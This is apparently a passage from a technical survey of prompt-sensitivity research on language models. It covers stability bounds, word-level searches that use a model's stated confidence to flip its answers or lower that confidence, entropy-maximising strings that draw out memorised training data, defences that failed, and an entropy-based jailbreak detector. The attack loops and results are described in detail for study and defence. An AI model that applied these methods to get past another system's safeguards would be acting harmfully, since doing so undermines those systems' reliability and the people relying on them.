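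This shows that differences in the hidden state cause differences in the output, which was expected because the model computes the output from the hidden state. If the replacement had covered every token, the two runs would have been identical, so the remaining 0.73 presumably comes from earlier tokens that still differed. The experiment doesn't test whether the bound is close to the real change.

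An average difference of 2.49 means that the probability of the correct letter typically changed by a factor of about 12. That could happen without any change in which of the four letters was most likely. Some of the 12 prompt templates end with "Answer:" and others end with the text of the last option. After the second kind, a model might well start a new line before it gives a letter, which would make all four letters less likely as the next token. This may also help explain why, in most of the models, the template accounted for more of the variation in the output scores than the question did.

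The best evidence on how tight the bound is comes from a side experiment in which Liu and Chu used a random digit instead of the correct letter as the token y. The bound was higher for digits than for letters, but the actual difference between prompts was much smaller, so the bound is a poor guide to which answers will move.

The bound may still help to compare whole models. Within each model family, models with a higher average bound also scored higher on PromptSensiScore, an existing measure of how often different templates change whether an answer is correct. Liu and Chu call the correlation strong, but each family has only two or three models, and no model has more than 4 billion parameters.

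The paper also reports that typing errors usually moved the hidden state further than stray spaces or capitals, which moved it further than paraphrases. A typo can split a familiar word into several unusual tokens, whereas a paraphrase leaves most tokens as they were. The results for reordering are unclear because the paper's main text reports that rearranging the instructions had a larger effect than replacing one word, but its appendix reports the opposite.

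### How much disturbance the next token can survive

*Beyond Confidence* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies only the last step, from the final hidden state to the next token. The model's output layer stores a vector for each token, called its output embedding. The dot product of the hidden state with this embedding is the token's raw score, or logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. The Token Constraint Bound estimates how far the hidden state can move before these probabilities change by more than a chosen tolerance.

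The derivation again starts with a straight-line approximation. The Jacobian, a table of gradients, shows how each probability responds to each number in the hidden state. The change in the probabilities is at most the overall size of this table times the length of the disturbance. Dividing the tolerance ε by the table's size therefore gives the largest disturbance that should be safe:

δ = ε / √( Σ oᵢ² ‖wᵢ − μ‖² )

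In this formula, oᵢ is the probability of token i, wᵢ is its output embedding, and μ is the average of all the embeddings, weighted by probability. Liu and colleagues set ε to 1.

Two predictions with the same probabilities can have different values of δ, because δ also depends on how far apart the embeddings are. The table shows invented cases with only two possible tokens. Its last column gives the smallest disturbance that actually changes the top token, which with two tokens is exactly the difference between the logits divided by the distance between the embeddings.

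| Probability of the top token | Distance between embeddings | Token Constraint Bound | Smallest disturbance that changes the top token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1 | 7.9 | 2.2 |
| 0.90 | 3 | 2.6 | 0.73 |
| 0.80 | 1 | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.60 | 1 | 2.9 | 0.41 |

The second and third rows show that a confident prediction can be fragile. A disturbance of 0.73 is enough to overturn the prediction made at 90%, while overturning the one made at 80% takes at least 1.4. The same movement of the hidden state changes the logit difference more when the embeddings are further apart.

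In every row of the table, a disturbance well within the bound can also change the top token. One reason is that a tolerance of 1 is generous enough to let the answer flip, since going from a 90/10 split to an even one moves the probabilities a Euclidean distance of only 0.57. The straight-line approximation makes this worse for confident predictions, because the probabilities change slowly at first and faster near the tie. The bound also ranks the second and fourth rows in the wrong order.

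Measurements on Llama-3.1-8B, a model from 2024, show a similar problem. Liu and colleagues compared the bound with the effective vocabulary size, which is 1 when one token has all the probability and higher when several tokens share it. The correlation over 309 varied prompts was 0.95, so the bound was usually higher when the model was less decided. The bound's correlation with the top token's lead in logits was −0.40, so it tended to be lower when the lead was larger. If 100 tokens each have a probability of about 1%, a small move in the hidden state can't change any single probability by much, so the bound is high even though a tiny change is enough to put a different token on top.

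Among 360 prompts that produced confident predictions, the bound behaved more as hoped, with a correlation of 0.62 with the top token's lead and only 0.08 with the effective vocabulary size. The lead therefore accounts for about 38% of the variation in the bound, and the embeddings could explain some of the rest.

Liu and colleagues also moved the embeddings of competing tokens closer together or further apart while holding the probabilities fixed. For 90% of prompts, the bound changed in the direction they predicted. This confirms that the formula responds to the embeddings, but it doesn't show that the bound predicts flips. Testing that would require disturbing the hidden state by increasing amounts and recording when the top token changes, which none of the main experiments does.

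The closest Liu and colleagues come is an experiment in choosing prompts. When they selected prompts for a high bound as well as for accuracy, the worst-case accuracy after edits was 65%, compared with 40% when they selected prompts by the probability of the right answer and 25% for the original prompts. These results are promising, but they describe a related table of results as "illustrative of observed trends", so it is hard to know how reliable the numbers are.

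A high bound doesn't mean the answer is right. Llama-3.1-8B answered one arithmetic word problem correctly every time with the original prompt, and the bound was 8.2. After Liu and colleagues added the clarification "(7 days)", the model was always wrong and the bound rose to 47. With another prompt, it was also always wrong, and the bound was about 49,000. So an edit that raises stability can do more harm than one that lowers it.

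### Sensitivity compared with entropy

Hiremath and Hiremath approach the problem from the output. They argue that a model whose answers change easily should express doubt, so the dangerous prompts are those where sensitivity exceeds uncertainty. Their score for a prompt x is

SUA(x) = S(x) − λH(x)

The name stands for Sensitivity–Uncertainty Alignment. S is the average difference between the model's probabilities on the original prompt and on edited versions of it, H is the entropy on the original prompt, and λ is the weight given to that entropy. A positive score suggests that the model is less stable than its confidence implies.

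In the earlier invented question, a model gives option A a probability of 0.85. One edit flips the answer to B at 0.85, and another leaves A on top at 0.40. With λ = 1 and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between two sets of probabilities, the entropy is 0.58. The flip has a divergence of 1.95 and the collapse 0.44. The score S would be 1.37, a clear warning, if the flip were the only possible edit, and −0.14 if the collapse were. If one edit in a hundred caused the flip and the rest changed nothing, the score would be −0.56. Because S is an average, a rare but serious failure barely affects it.

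Hiremath and Hiremath nevertheless present the score as a limit on the worst case:

worst-case risk ≤ ordinary risk + L × SUA(x) + κ

L is the maximum change in expected error per unit of divergence. κ corrects for models that commit to one reading of an ambiguous prompt, and is zero when the model's probabilities match the true ones.

This inequality can't be right as stated. Suppose the true probabilities of two answers are 0.7 and 0.3, and a model gives these probabilities however someone words the question. Its ordinary risk is 0.3, its sensitivity is 0, its entropy is 0.61, and κ is 0. With L = λ = 1, the inequality puts the worst-case risk at no more than 0.3 − 0.61 = −0.31. This is impossible because an error rate can't be negative and the worst-case risk can't be lower than the ordinary risk.

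The mistake is in the last step of the proof. An earlier line uses the largest divergence that any edit causes, but Hiremath and Hiremath replace it with S, the average, which is no larger than the maximum. They also subtract an entropy term at least as large as the one they derived. Both changes lower the limit without justification, so the proof does not support the final result.

Even a corrected version would cover only some failures, because the theorem defines risk by the model's own probabilities, not by the correct answer. When the model goes from 85% on A, the correct answer, to 85% on B, its risk stays at 15%. The collapse to 40% on A raises the risk to 60%, although the model still answers correctly.

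Hiremath and Hiremath propose training a model to minimise the average SUA(x) over prompts, counting negative scores as zero. Their loss combines the ordinary task loss with a penalty for changing the output on edited prompts and a term that aligns entropy with sensitivity. A model can lower the score by becoming more stable, which is the aim, or by becoming less confident everywhere. The task loss has to prevent the second outcome because the score does not penalise underconfidence.

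The score could still be a useful warning sign even though the theorem's proof is faulty. Hiremath and Hiremath report that it predicted failures more reliably than entropy, agreement among samples, or a standard method of recalibrating confidence, and this empirical claim doesn't depend on the proof.

### Stable decisions and committees of models

In the doctoral thesis *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Maloyan (2026) traces many different attacks to one cause: a model's output is too sensitive to small local changes in its input tokens. Maloyan defines two measures of stability. The one for generated text, R_stab, compares the output probabilities at each step before and after a small edit. It can use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far each of two sets of probabilities is from their average. Unlike the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the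 Jensen–Shannon divergence has an upper limit, and with base-2 logarithms it lies between 0 and 1. The invented flip scores 0.56 and the collapse 0.17.

The other measure, R_class, applies to systems that output a decision, such as a verdict on which of two answers is better. It is the expected probability that the decision stays the same after a small edit. For attacks that make only small local changes, Maloyan proves that

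V ≤ 1 − R_class

where V is the system's vulnerability to a fixed family of attacks. The attack success rate is an estimate of V. If a system keeps its decision with probability 0.9, for example, such attacks should succeed at most 10% of the time.

How useful this limit is depends on which edits R_class covers. If R_class covers only random word swaps, it can be close to 100% even when an attacker who searches for edits always succeeds. The single-word robustness of Xu and colleagues, ρ, has the same weakness. The limit can apply to a searching attacker only if R_class accounts for the edits that the attacker would find. Measuring that requires running the same search, so the formula does not remove the need for one.

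Maloyan also analyses committees, in which several models vote and the majority decides. The justification is Condorcet's jury theorem, under which a larger committee is more likely to be right if its members make independent errors and each is right more than half the time. Seven independent models that are each right 70% of the time reach the correct majority 87% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is correct only 29% of the time. If all seven always make the same mistakes, the committee is no more accurate than a single model.

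In the experiments, attacks succeeded 73.8% of the time against the small open model Gemma-3-4B alone and 19.3% of the time against a committee of seven different models. The theorem doesn't explain this result, because Gemma-3-4B was right no more than half the time. It is also doubtful that the models err independently, since up to 62.6% of successful attacks on one open model also worked on another. Maloyan attributes the improvement to the variety of models in the committee.

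Maloyan notes that a theorem about accuracy does not by itself establish robustness. A committee can be right more often on ordinary inputs and still change its decision when someone makes a small edit. The measured reduction is evidence for committees, but it concerns instructions that an attacker plants in the text, which are very different from a user's choice of synonym.

### Changes in how words combine

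A model may give the same answer to two prompts while relying on different parts of the question. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, try to detect this by measuring the effects of combinations of words. They start with v, the logarithm of the odds that the model gives to the correct token. They then mask words in every possible combination and record v each time. For two words, the interaction is

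I = v(both words) − v(first only) − v(second only) + v(neither)

In "He is a green hand", the words "green" and "hand" together suggest a beginner, though neither does alone. If v is 2.0 with both words, 0.2 with only "green", 0.1 with only "hand", and 0 with neither, the interaction is 2.0 − 0.2 − 0.1 + 0 = 1.7. Larger sets of words follow the same pattern of adding and subtracting.

The separate effects and interactions always add up to the model's exact output. This is an algebraic identity that holds for any function, so it isn't evidence that the model works this way. The strongest 3 to 5% of interactions were enough to reproduce the output closely, which is more informative.

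Qin and colleagues then changed only the formatting, for example from "Answers:" to "ANSWERS::", and measured how much the important interactions changed. Their metric, Interaction-based Prompt Sensitivity (IPS), divides the change in each interaction by the average of its two absolute sizes:

|I − I′| / ((|I| + |I′|) / 2)

It then averages the results over interactions, pairs of templates and questions. Scores range from 0 to 2. In a question about which animal does not lay eggs, the interaction between "lay" and "eggs" went from 0.624 to 0.608, which scores 0.03. The interaction between "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" went from 0.518 to −0.059, which scores 2.

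Across 50 open models with up to 72 billion parameters, the metric ranged from 1.268 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.752 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. Even the lowest value is more than 60% of the maximum possible score of 2, but the formula makes high values likely. Any interaction that changes sign scores 2, even if it only changes from 0.11 to −0.01, and interactions that just pass the threshold of 0.1 count as much as the strongest.

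Qin and colleagues report that models with higher IPS had lower output consistency, meaning they gave the same answer across templates less often. The main text gives the direction of this correlation but no coefficient. The paper's correlations of 0.9905 and 0.9957 measure how stable the ranking of the models is when the threshold changes.

In examples where the answer didn't change, 60 to 80% of the important interactions were still unstable. Qin and colleagues see this as hidden instability that tests of the output miss. The instability could also be harmless if the changes cancel out, as they must have, at least roughly, when the answer stayed the same. A good test would be whether the questions with unstable interactions are the ones where the next edit flips the answer.

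The metric fell as model size increased within each series. It also fell with instruction tuning and when the prompt included worked examples, and even one example made a large difference. The improvement was mostly in interactions between a few words, while interactions involving most of the words in the question stayed unstable. The metric was higher for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network, than for models that use all their parameters for every token. The trends with size and instruction tuning suggest that results from small models without instruction tuning probably overstate the sensitivity of larger chat models.

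### From a bound to a prediction

Predicting whether an edit will flip an answer requires knowing how far the edit moves the final hidden state and how far that state must move before another token becomes the most likely. Liu and Chu measured the first distance, and Liu and colleagues tried to estimate the second, but neither group combined the two on the same model and prompts.

Comparing their published numbers shows why distance isn't enough to predict whether an answer will change. Changing the template moved the hidden state of Llama3.2-3B by up to about 70. For several versions of a question about whether 9.11 is greater than 9.9, the Token Constraint Bound of Llama-3.1-8B was between 0.7 and 4.5. The comparison is rough, because the models differ and the bound reached the thousands on other questions. But if distance alone decided the answer, almost any change of template could be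 expected to overturn answers like these. Most of the movement is probably in directions that hardly affect the choice between the top tokens, and a bound that uses only lengths can't account for that.

Xu and colleagues avoid this difficulty because they count a flip only after running the classifier on the edited sentence.

It is also unclear how well these theories would hold for the largest current models. Liu and Chu tested models of up to 4 billion parameters, Liu and colleagues mainly tested one model of 8 billion, and Qin and colleagues tested models of up to 72 billion. Maloyan's experiments include proprietary GPT and Claude models, but they measure attack success, not hidden states. The Taylor bound requires gradients and the Token Constraint Bound requires the output embeddings, so for most commercial models only the developers could compute either.

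## Word-level searches that lower a model's confidence

Outsiders can rarely compute the theoretical limits on a commercial model's sensitivity, but anyone can ask the model how confident it is and use the reply to judge whether an edit to the prompt has weakened its answer. Three studies from 2025 built word-level searches on this idea. Two use stated confidence to guide the search toward wrong answers, while the third aims to lower confidence itself.

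### The search loop

The searches adapt older attacks on classifiers, such as TextFooler. A typical one works like this:

1. Ask the question and record the answer and the stated confidence.
2. Delete one word at a time, ask again, and rank the words by how far the confidence falls without them.
3. Take the top-ranked word and propose substitutes, such as synonyms or misspellings. Discard any that make the prompt too different from the original according to a similarity score.
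4. Ask again with each remaining substitute. Keep a substitute if the confidence falls, and otherwise put the old word back.
5. Go on to the next word. Stop when the answer flips or the query budget runs out.

Suppose a model answers "Which gas do plants mainly absorb from air?" with "carbon dioxide, 90%". Deleting words shows that its confidence depends most on "plants", then on "absorb", then on "air". With invented numbers, the search could continue as follows:

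| Substitution tried | Answer and stated confidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| "plants" → "vegetation" | carbon dioxide, 90% | discard |
| "plants" → "flora" | carbon dioxide, 80% | keep |
| "absorb" → "ingest" | carbon dioxide, 85% | discard |
| "absorb" → "imbibe" | carbon dioxide, 60% | keep |
| "air" → "atmosphere" | oxygen, 70% | stop |

This takes 14 calls to the model: one for the original question, eight for the deletions and five for the substitutions. The first four substitutions would have been uninformative to a search that used only the model's answers. Older attacks that use only answers, such as SSPAttack, avoid this problem by changing many words at once until the answer flips, then making the text more like the original while keeping the answer wrong.

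### Stated confidence as a guide to wrong answers

In *Confidence Elicitation*, Formento, Foo and Ng (2025) tested a guided search on two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. The models labelled film reviews as positive or negative (the SST-2 dataset), sorted news stories by topic (AG News), and answered yes-or-no questions that require several facts (StrategyQA). The search picks up to five words at random and tries synonyms for each. It skips the ranking step, which saves the model calls that ranking would need.

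The method's confidence score combines stated confidence with agreement among guesses. One prompt asks the model for several guesses (20 for reviews and news). Another asks it to rate its confidence in each guess on a five-step scale from "Lowest" to "Highest", worth 1 to 5 points. The probability of a label is the mean of a Dirichlet distribution, which here equals the label's share of the points. If the model guesses "positive" with high confidence (4 points), "positive" with medium confidence (3) and "negative" with the lowest confidence (1), the score for "positive" is 7/8, about 0.88. The method also adds small constants, which change the result slightly.

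An edit counted only if its similarity to the original was at least 0.84 according to a sentence encoder, a model that compares the meanings of texts. The table compares the guided search with the more successful of SSPAttack and TextHoaxer, two attacks that use only the model's answers.

| Model and task | Success rate, guided search | Success rate, best answer-only attack | Queries per success, guided search | Queries per success, best answer-only attack |
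|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, film reviews | 19.7% | 9.7% | 26 | 83 |
| Llama-3-8B, news | 30.7% | 26.7% | 42 | 153 |
| Llama-3-8B, StrategyQA | 45.7% | 29.7% | 11 | 20 |
| Mistral-7B, film reviews | 17.9% | 16.1% | 25 | 184 |
| Mistral-7B, news | 38.3% | 26.4% | 43 | 77 |
| Mistral-7B, StrategyQA | 39.3% | 31.0% | 11 | 21 |

The guided search had the highest success rate in all six cases, although its lead was under two points for Mistral-7B on film reviews. The saving in queries is less general than the table suggests because the table counts queries only for successful attacks. If failed attempts are included, the guided search used about twice as many queries as SSPAttack on film reviews and roughly the same number on StrategyQA. Its queries also seem to be slow, probably because each involves many guesses. On film reviews with Llama-3-8B, the whole run took 17.5 hours, compared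 with 6.5 for TextHoaxer.

These success rates are far below the 93.5% that Xu and colleagues reported for single-word edits to film reviews with BERT. This doesn't show that Llama-3-8B is more robust, because Xu and colleagues could insert any of the 50 words with the highest κ in any position, while the guided search could only replace a few randomly chosen words with synonyms. The guided search succeeded more often when Formento and colleagues let it replace more words and try more synonyms for each, at least where the text was long enough.

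One of their examples is a review that says "the film is a refreshingly serious look at young women". Llama-3-8B labelled it positive, with a score of 0.13 for "negative". Replacing "refreshingly" with "blithely" raised that score to 0.33, and replacing "look" with "heed" raised it to 0.78, which flipped the label.

The new label may not be wrong, since "refreshingly" expressed much of the praise and "a blithely serious heed at young women" is barely English. The model's response to a later change, made after the label had flipped, is harder to defend. Replacing "fanciful" with "awesome" elsewhere in the review should have made it sound more positive, but the score for "negative" rose to 0.94.

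The similarity check therefore let through some awkward text. The edits also raised perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. It rose from about 70 to 111 for the film reviews that fooled Llama-3-8B, and from 105 to 206 for the StrategyQA questions.

Chen, Tang and Chen (2025), in *Exploiting Prompt-induced Confidence for Black-Box Attacks on LLMs*, also attacked Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on three classification tasks. They showed that stated confidence can vary considerably with the template, the fixed wording around the text to be classified, even when the prediction stays the same. Their Prompt-Guided Ensemble Attack exploits this variation by using confidence readings to estimate which words are most vulnerable, then applying an ensemble of word substitutions guided by those estimates. They report that this raises the attack success rate and uses queries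 more efficiently while preserving the text's meaning.

The result about templates makes a fall in stated confidence harder to interpret. If a new template can lower confidence by 15 points without changing the prediction, a 15-point fall after a word swap isn't strong evidence that the word matters. A search that uses one fixed template may also find edits that depend on quirks of that template and may not work with another.

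### Searches that aim at confidence itself

Obadinma and Zhu tried to lower stated confidence and then checked how this affected the answers. They used 200 questions each from the datasets StrategyQA, MedMCQA (medical exam questions) and TruthfulQA (questions about common misconceptions). They asked for confidence in four ways: directly with the answer, after step-by-step reasoning, as a number for each step followed by an overall number, and as an average over several sampled answers.

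Two of their attacks rank words by deleting them, as in the loop above. One substitutes synonyms, and the other also makes character edits such as common typos. The other two skip the ranking and try random edits. One of them makes typos, and the other mixes synonym swaps, word deletions and swaps of neighbouring words. The table gives average results for edits to the user's question.

| Attack and model | Fall in average confidence | Questions where confidence fell | Average fall on those questions | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed |
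|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked synonyms, Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 | 5.8 points | 29.3% | 18.5 points | 22.2% | 34.9% |
| Random word edits, Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 | 7.6 points | 42.5% | 17.6 points | 42.0% | 74.0% |
| Random word edits, Llama-3-70B | 4.7 points | 32.5% | 13.2 points | 26.6% | 61.5% |
| Random word edits, GPT-4o | 4.8 points | 37.9% | 11.1 points | 13.3% | 32.5% |
| Ranked words, including typos, Llama-3-70B | 4.2 points | 27.3% | 13.7 points | 13.0% | 29.5% |
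| Ranked words, including typos, GPT-4o | 6.6 points | 46.7% | 11.9 points | 25.0% | 58.4% |

These attacks failed to lower confidence on more than half of the questions. Where confidence did fall, it fell by an average of 11 to 19 percentage points, which would reduce a stated 90% to between 71% and 79%. The attacks changed wrong answers more often than right ones, and some of the new answers may have been correct.

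In their paper's introduction, Obadinma and Zhu report reductions in average confidence of up to 30%, but reductions that large are extreme cases. The largest fall they give for the optimised attacks is 29.5 points, for Llama-3-8B with step-by-step reasoning. That attack optimises a single string of words to lower the model's stated confidence when added to many different prompts. Random typos did about as well in one case. When GPT-3.5 gave a confidence score for each step on StrategyQA, typos lowered its confidence on 84.5% of the questions by an average of 35.8 points, or about 30 points across all the questions.

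Obadinma and Zhu also report that attacks changed up to 100% of the answers that were originally correct. One of the 100% results is for Llama-3-8B with step-by-step reasoning on TruthfulQA, where the four attacks changed 14.3%, 28.6%, 85.7% and 100% of the right answers. These are all multiples of one seventh, and the percentages for wrong answers fit a total of 193. The model had therefore apparently answered only 7 of the 200 questions correctly, far fewer than it should get by guessing, so there may have been a problem with the prompt or with how the software read the answers. By the same reasoning, it got 51 of 200 medical questions right. The combined averages in the table include these results, so they probably overstate how easily the attacks change a working system's right answers. For GPT-3.5, the ranked synonym attack changed at most 23.1% of the right answers in any combination.

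Attacks on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer writes, lowered confidence further, with random word edits reducing it by an average of 11.2 points. An attacker has to get the edits into the developer's own text, but they then affect every later question. Editing the worked example in the prompt lowered confidence less, by 9.0 points, but changed more answers.

By contrast, attacks designed only to cause wrong answers barely affected confidence. Obadinma and Zhu compared stated confidence on ordinary film reviews and on AdvGLUE, a set of adversarial versions of such reviews. Confidence fell by at most 5%, even though such edits reduce accuracy. A user relying on stated confidence would have had little warning of the errors.

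The newest models in the three word-level studies are GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, both from 2024. Random word edits lowered confidence less in these two models than in Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, and changed fewer right answers. It would be risky to extrapolate from two models to the frontier models of late 2026, especially since these two were sampled less thoroughly because of the cost.

### How much of the fall comes from searching

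As a control, Obadinma and Zhu deleted words from each question one after another, starting with the most important. The model's stated confidence went up and down erratically, though it should have fallen steadily if it reflected how well the model could answer what was left. With most of the question gone, confidence was still within 15% of its original level on average, but the answers changed more and more often as words were deleted. Obadinma and Zhu conclude that large reductions in confidence require optimisation.

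That conclusion is reasonable, but some of the search's advantage over random edits may come from trying many edits and keeping the worst result. Suppose a model states 90% confidence on nine out of ten edited prompts and 70% on the tenth, regardless of what the edits are. A random edit lowers its confidence by 2 points on average. A search that tries ten edits has a 65% chance of finding at least one 20-point fall, so its average result is a fall of 13 points. With 20 tries, the average rises to almost 18 points, even though the model is no more erratic.

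Such selection could help explain why random word edits lowered confidence more than the ranked synonym attack in the table above. But the random attack could also delete and reorder words, which may account for some of the difference. A better test would compare ranked and random searches that use the same kinds of edit and the same number of calls, then try each winning prompt again in fresh runs.

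As a more useful control for the optimised strings, Obadinma and Zhu added 20 random words related to confidence to the system prompt. These lowered Llama-3-8B's average confidence by 0.3 points, compared with 10.3 for the optimised strings, so the search greatly affected confidence. It affected the answers much less, as the random words changed 45.2% of Llama-3-8B's right answers and the optimised strings changed 55.9%. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 5.9% and 6.9%. Almost any irrelevant addition to the prompt seems to have been enough to cause most of these changes.

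Other experiments in the study suggest that a model's stated confidence is only loosely tied to its answer. Confidence tended to change most when the answer changed, but a version of the attack that targeted only confidence could lower it without relying much on changed answers. The attacks also widened the gap between the model's stated confidence and the confidence implied by its token probabilities. Relaxing the similarity limit made the attacks only slightly more effective, so they don't seem to work mainly by straying further from the original meaning.

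### Defences that failed

Obadinma and Zhu tested existing defences against a more natural-sounding version of the optimised strings. Two of these defences change the prompt before the model answers. One has a language model paraphrase the prompt, and the other, SmoothLLM, makes several randomly altered copies and combines the answers to them.

Neither paraphrasing nor SmoothLLM gave much protection on Llama-3-8B, and both changed the model's stated confidence on prompts that nobody had attacked. Paraphrasing did so on between 34% and 92% of unattacked prompts, depending on the dataset and how the model was asked for its confidence. On StrategyQA, with confidence stated directly, paraphrasing raised average confidence by 24.8 points. SmoothLLM changed the stated confidence on between 71.5% and 100% of unattacked prompts.

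These side effects are not surprising, because if a model's confidence depends on wording, rewording a prompt to remove a harmful string also changes the confidence. The defences were designed to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce content it would normally refuse. To stop a jailbreak, the system only has to preserve a refusal, which is much easier than preserving a confidence score.

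Obadinma and Zhu also tried a filter that blocks improbable text and a scanning tool called LLM-Guard. Both usually let through more than half of the attacked prompts that had lowered confidence. None of these tests covered synonym swaps or typos, which leave far less unusual text for a filter to find.

### Can stated confidence be both informative and easy to manipulate?

Formento and colleagues argue that their search works because stated confidence is well calibrated, while Obadinma and Zhu show that small edits can distort that confidence. Both can be true, because calibration is measured over a set of ordinary questions, and a search looks for unusual prompts outside that set.

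Suppose a model is right 90% of the time when it states 90% confidence and 70% of the time when it states 70%. A search edits questions from the 90% group so that the stated confidence falls to 70% but the answers stay the same. The model is still right about 90% of the time, so it is underconfident by 20 points on the edited questions, though it remains calibrated on the originals. Obadinma and Zhu found notable underconfidence after their attacks.

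A search can also work with uncalibrated confidence, because it only needs to compare two edited prompts and pick the one closer to a flip. A model that halved all its stated percentages would be badly calibrated, but the search would work just as well. The perfectly calibrated model described by Lin and colleagues would not help a search, because it reports 70% for every answer and so gives no way to rank the prompts.

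The measurements by Formento and colleagues fit this distinction. Over 500 examples per task, the expected calibration error was between 0.05 and 0.15. The scores for ranking right answers above wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance, were above 0.95 for film reviews but only about 0.65 for StrategyQA. Attacks succeeded about twice as often on StrategyQA. A likely reason is that both models got only about 60% of its yes-or-no questions right. Many of their answers were probably close to guesses and therefore easy to flip, regardless of how well the models' confidence matched their accuracy.

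It is also unclear how much the stated confidence contributed to these attacks. Formento and colleagues compared their search with a method that uses no feedback, which succeeded on less than 4% of texts, but that method also proposes its edits differently. Running the same loop with the same synonyms, but keeping substitutions at random, would isolate the effect of the confidence score.

The deletion control suggests that a single stated confidence number would often be a poor guide for an attacker. Formento and colleagues used a score based on up to 20 rated guesses, which can reflect changes too small to appear in one round percentage. If that explains the difference, their results support stated confidence as a guide only when the attacker collects many readings for each edit.

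### Maximising uncertainty directly

With white-box access, a search can use the model's actual probabilities instead of its statements about itself. Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025), in *Retracing the Past*, looked for short strings of tokens that make a model as uncertain as possible. For a string of L tokens, they maximise

(1/L) × (H₁ + H₂ + … + H_L)

where H₁ is the entropy of the model's prediction for the first token, H₂ for the second, and so on. The objective therefore covers the whole string. Maximising only the entropy of the prediction after the last token was less effective.

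The options here are all the tokens in the vocabulary, rather than the four in the earlier example, so high entropy means high uncertainty about the next token. The search also doesn't have to preserve the meaning of an original question, and the strings it produces are mostly gibberish.

Ko and colleagues wanted to find out when models reproduce passages from their training data. They first gave Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) 500 prompts that told it to keep repeating a word. In 78% of cases the model eventually stopped repeating, usually to produce something meaningless but sometimes to produce a memorised passage. Sustained high entropy came before the memorised text, whereas other outputs showed only weaker or shorter rises. Ko and colleagues suggest that high entropy is necessary for a model to release memorised text, though they do not claim that it is sufficient. Necessity is a strong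 conclusion to draw from the cases they observed.

They then counted how often the strings they had optimised for high entropy led to at least 50 consecutive tokens of memorised text. For Llama 2, the rate was 22.2%, compared with 10.8% for strings of random tokens. For Llama 1 (65 billion parameters) the rates were 16.0% and 7.4%, and for OLMo (7 billion) they were 6.0% and 1.2%. The search raised the rate in all three models, but in the two larger ones random strings reached nearly half the rate of optimised strings.

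All three are base models, which developers have not yet trained to behave as assistants. On the chat version of Llama 2, optimised and random strings both had a rate of 1.2%. Ko and colleagues also used the chat versions of Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). They got higher rates from chat models only after retraining them, which a user of a hosted model usually can't do.

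### Detecting attacks from entropy

If optimised text raises a model's uncertainty, a developer can check incoming prompts for that rise. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, built a detector for jailbreaks that append an optimised string to a harmful request. Such a string can be fluent enough to pass a filter based on average perplexity.

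The detector computes the entropy of the model's next-token prediction at each token of the user's message. It subtracts the median entropy of the system prompt and divides by a measure of the system prompt's spread, which gives a score Z for each token. It then keeps a running total:

W = max(0, previous W + Z)

The running total grows when entropy stays above normal and returns to zero when entropy is low for long enough. The detector raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. If five tokens have scores of 0.2, −0.5, 1.5, 1.2 and 1.8, the totals are 0.2, 0, 1.5, 2.7 and 4.5, so a threshold of 4 triggers the alarm at the fifth token. The total was last zero at the second token, so the detector estimates that the attack began at the third.

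Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested the detector on 1,012 attacks and 1,012 harmless prompts for each of six chat models: Llama-2 and Vicuna at 7 and 13 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 at 7 and 14 billion. They made the test harder by choosing harmless prompts with about the same perplexity as the fluent attacks. The detector's F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, ranged from 0.77 to 0.85. The best method based on perplexity in short stretches of text scored between 0.74 and 0.83.

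The running total seems to matter more than using entropy. On Llama-2-7B, the same method scored 0.82 with entropy and 0.87 with the improbability of each token that appeared. Alshaalan and Rodrigues kept entropy because the system prompt provides a natural baseline for it.

An F1 score from a test with equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts can make a detector look better than it is. On Llama-2-7B, about 20% of the alarms were for harmless prompts. Combined with the F1 score, this implies that the detector caught roughly 85% of the attacks and flagged roughly 22% of the harmless prompts. At those rates, if 100 of 10,000 incoming prompts were attacks, it would catch about 85 of them and raise more than 2,000 false alarms. Ordinary prompts should cause fewer false alarms than the difficult ones in this test, but the detector still works better as a first check than as a final decision.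 When Alshaalan and Rodrigues used it to decide which prompts to send to LLaMA Guard, a slower safety classifier, calls to LLaMA Guard fell by 17 to 22% at the best detection settings.

The detector is unlikely to stop the word-level searches described here. Its running total is designed to register a sustained rise in entropy and ignore brief spikes, but a synonym swap or a typo may affect only one or two tokens. Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested only strings added to the end of a message, and they note that attackers might learn to optimise for small changes in entropy. The method also needs token probabilities. A company that runs its own model has these, but one that receives only text from another company's model would need a substitute, such as estimating uncertainty from repeated samples.

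## Tree searches for prompts that leave a model undecided

If a program sends a model the same prompt five times and gets five different decisions, the model is undecided, and the program needs only the text of the replies to find that out. Researchers at the University of Illinois used this test to guide a search for prompts that leave a model undecided. They built it for language models that act as planners, choosing the next action for a car, a robot or a spacecraft. Their program can remove a sensor reading from the prompt, add noise to the numbers or shuffle the details. It can also combine these changes, so it has to search a tree of combinations.

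The search relies on two older techniques: adaptive stress testing, a method for finding failures in simulators, and Monte Carlo tree search, an algorithm best known from programs that play Go.

### Stress testing in a simulator

In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) tested ACAS X, an aircraft collision warning system, by searching for simulated encounters in which aircraft nearly collide. The US Federal Aviation Administration was still developing the system at the time.

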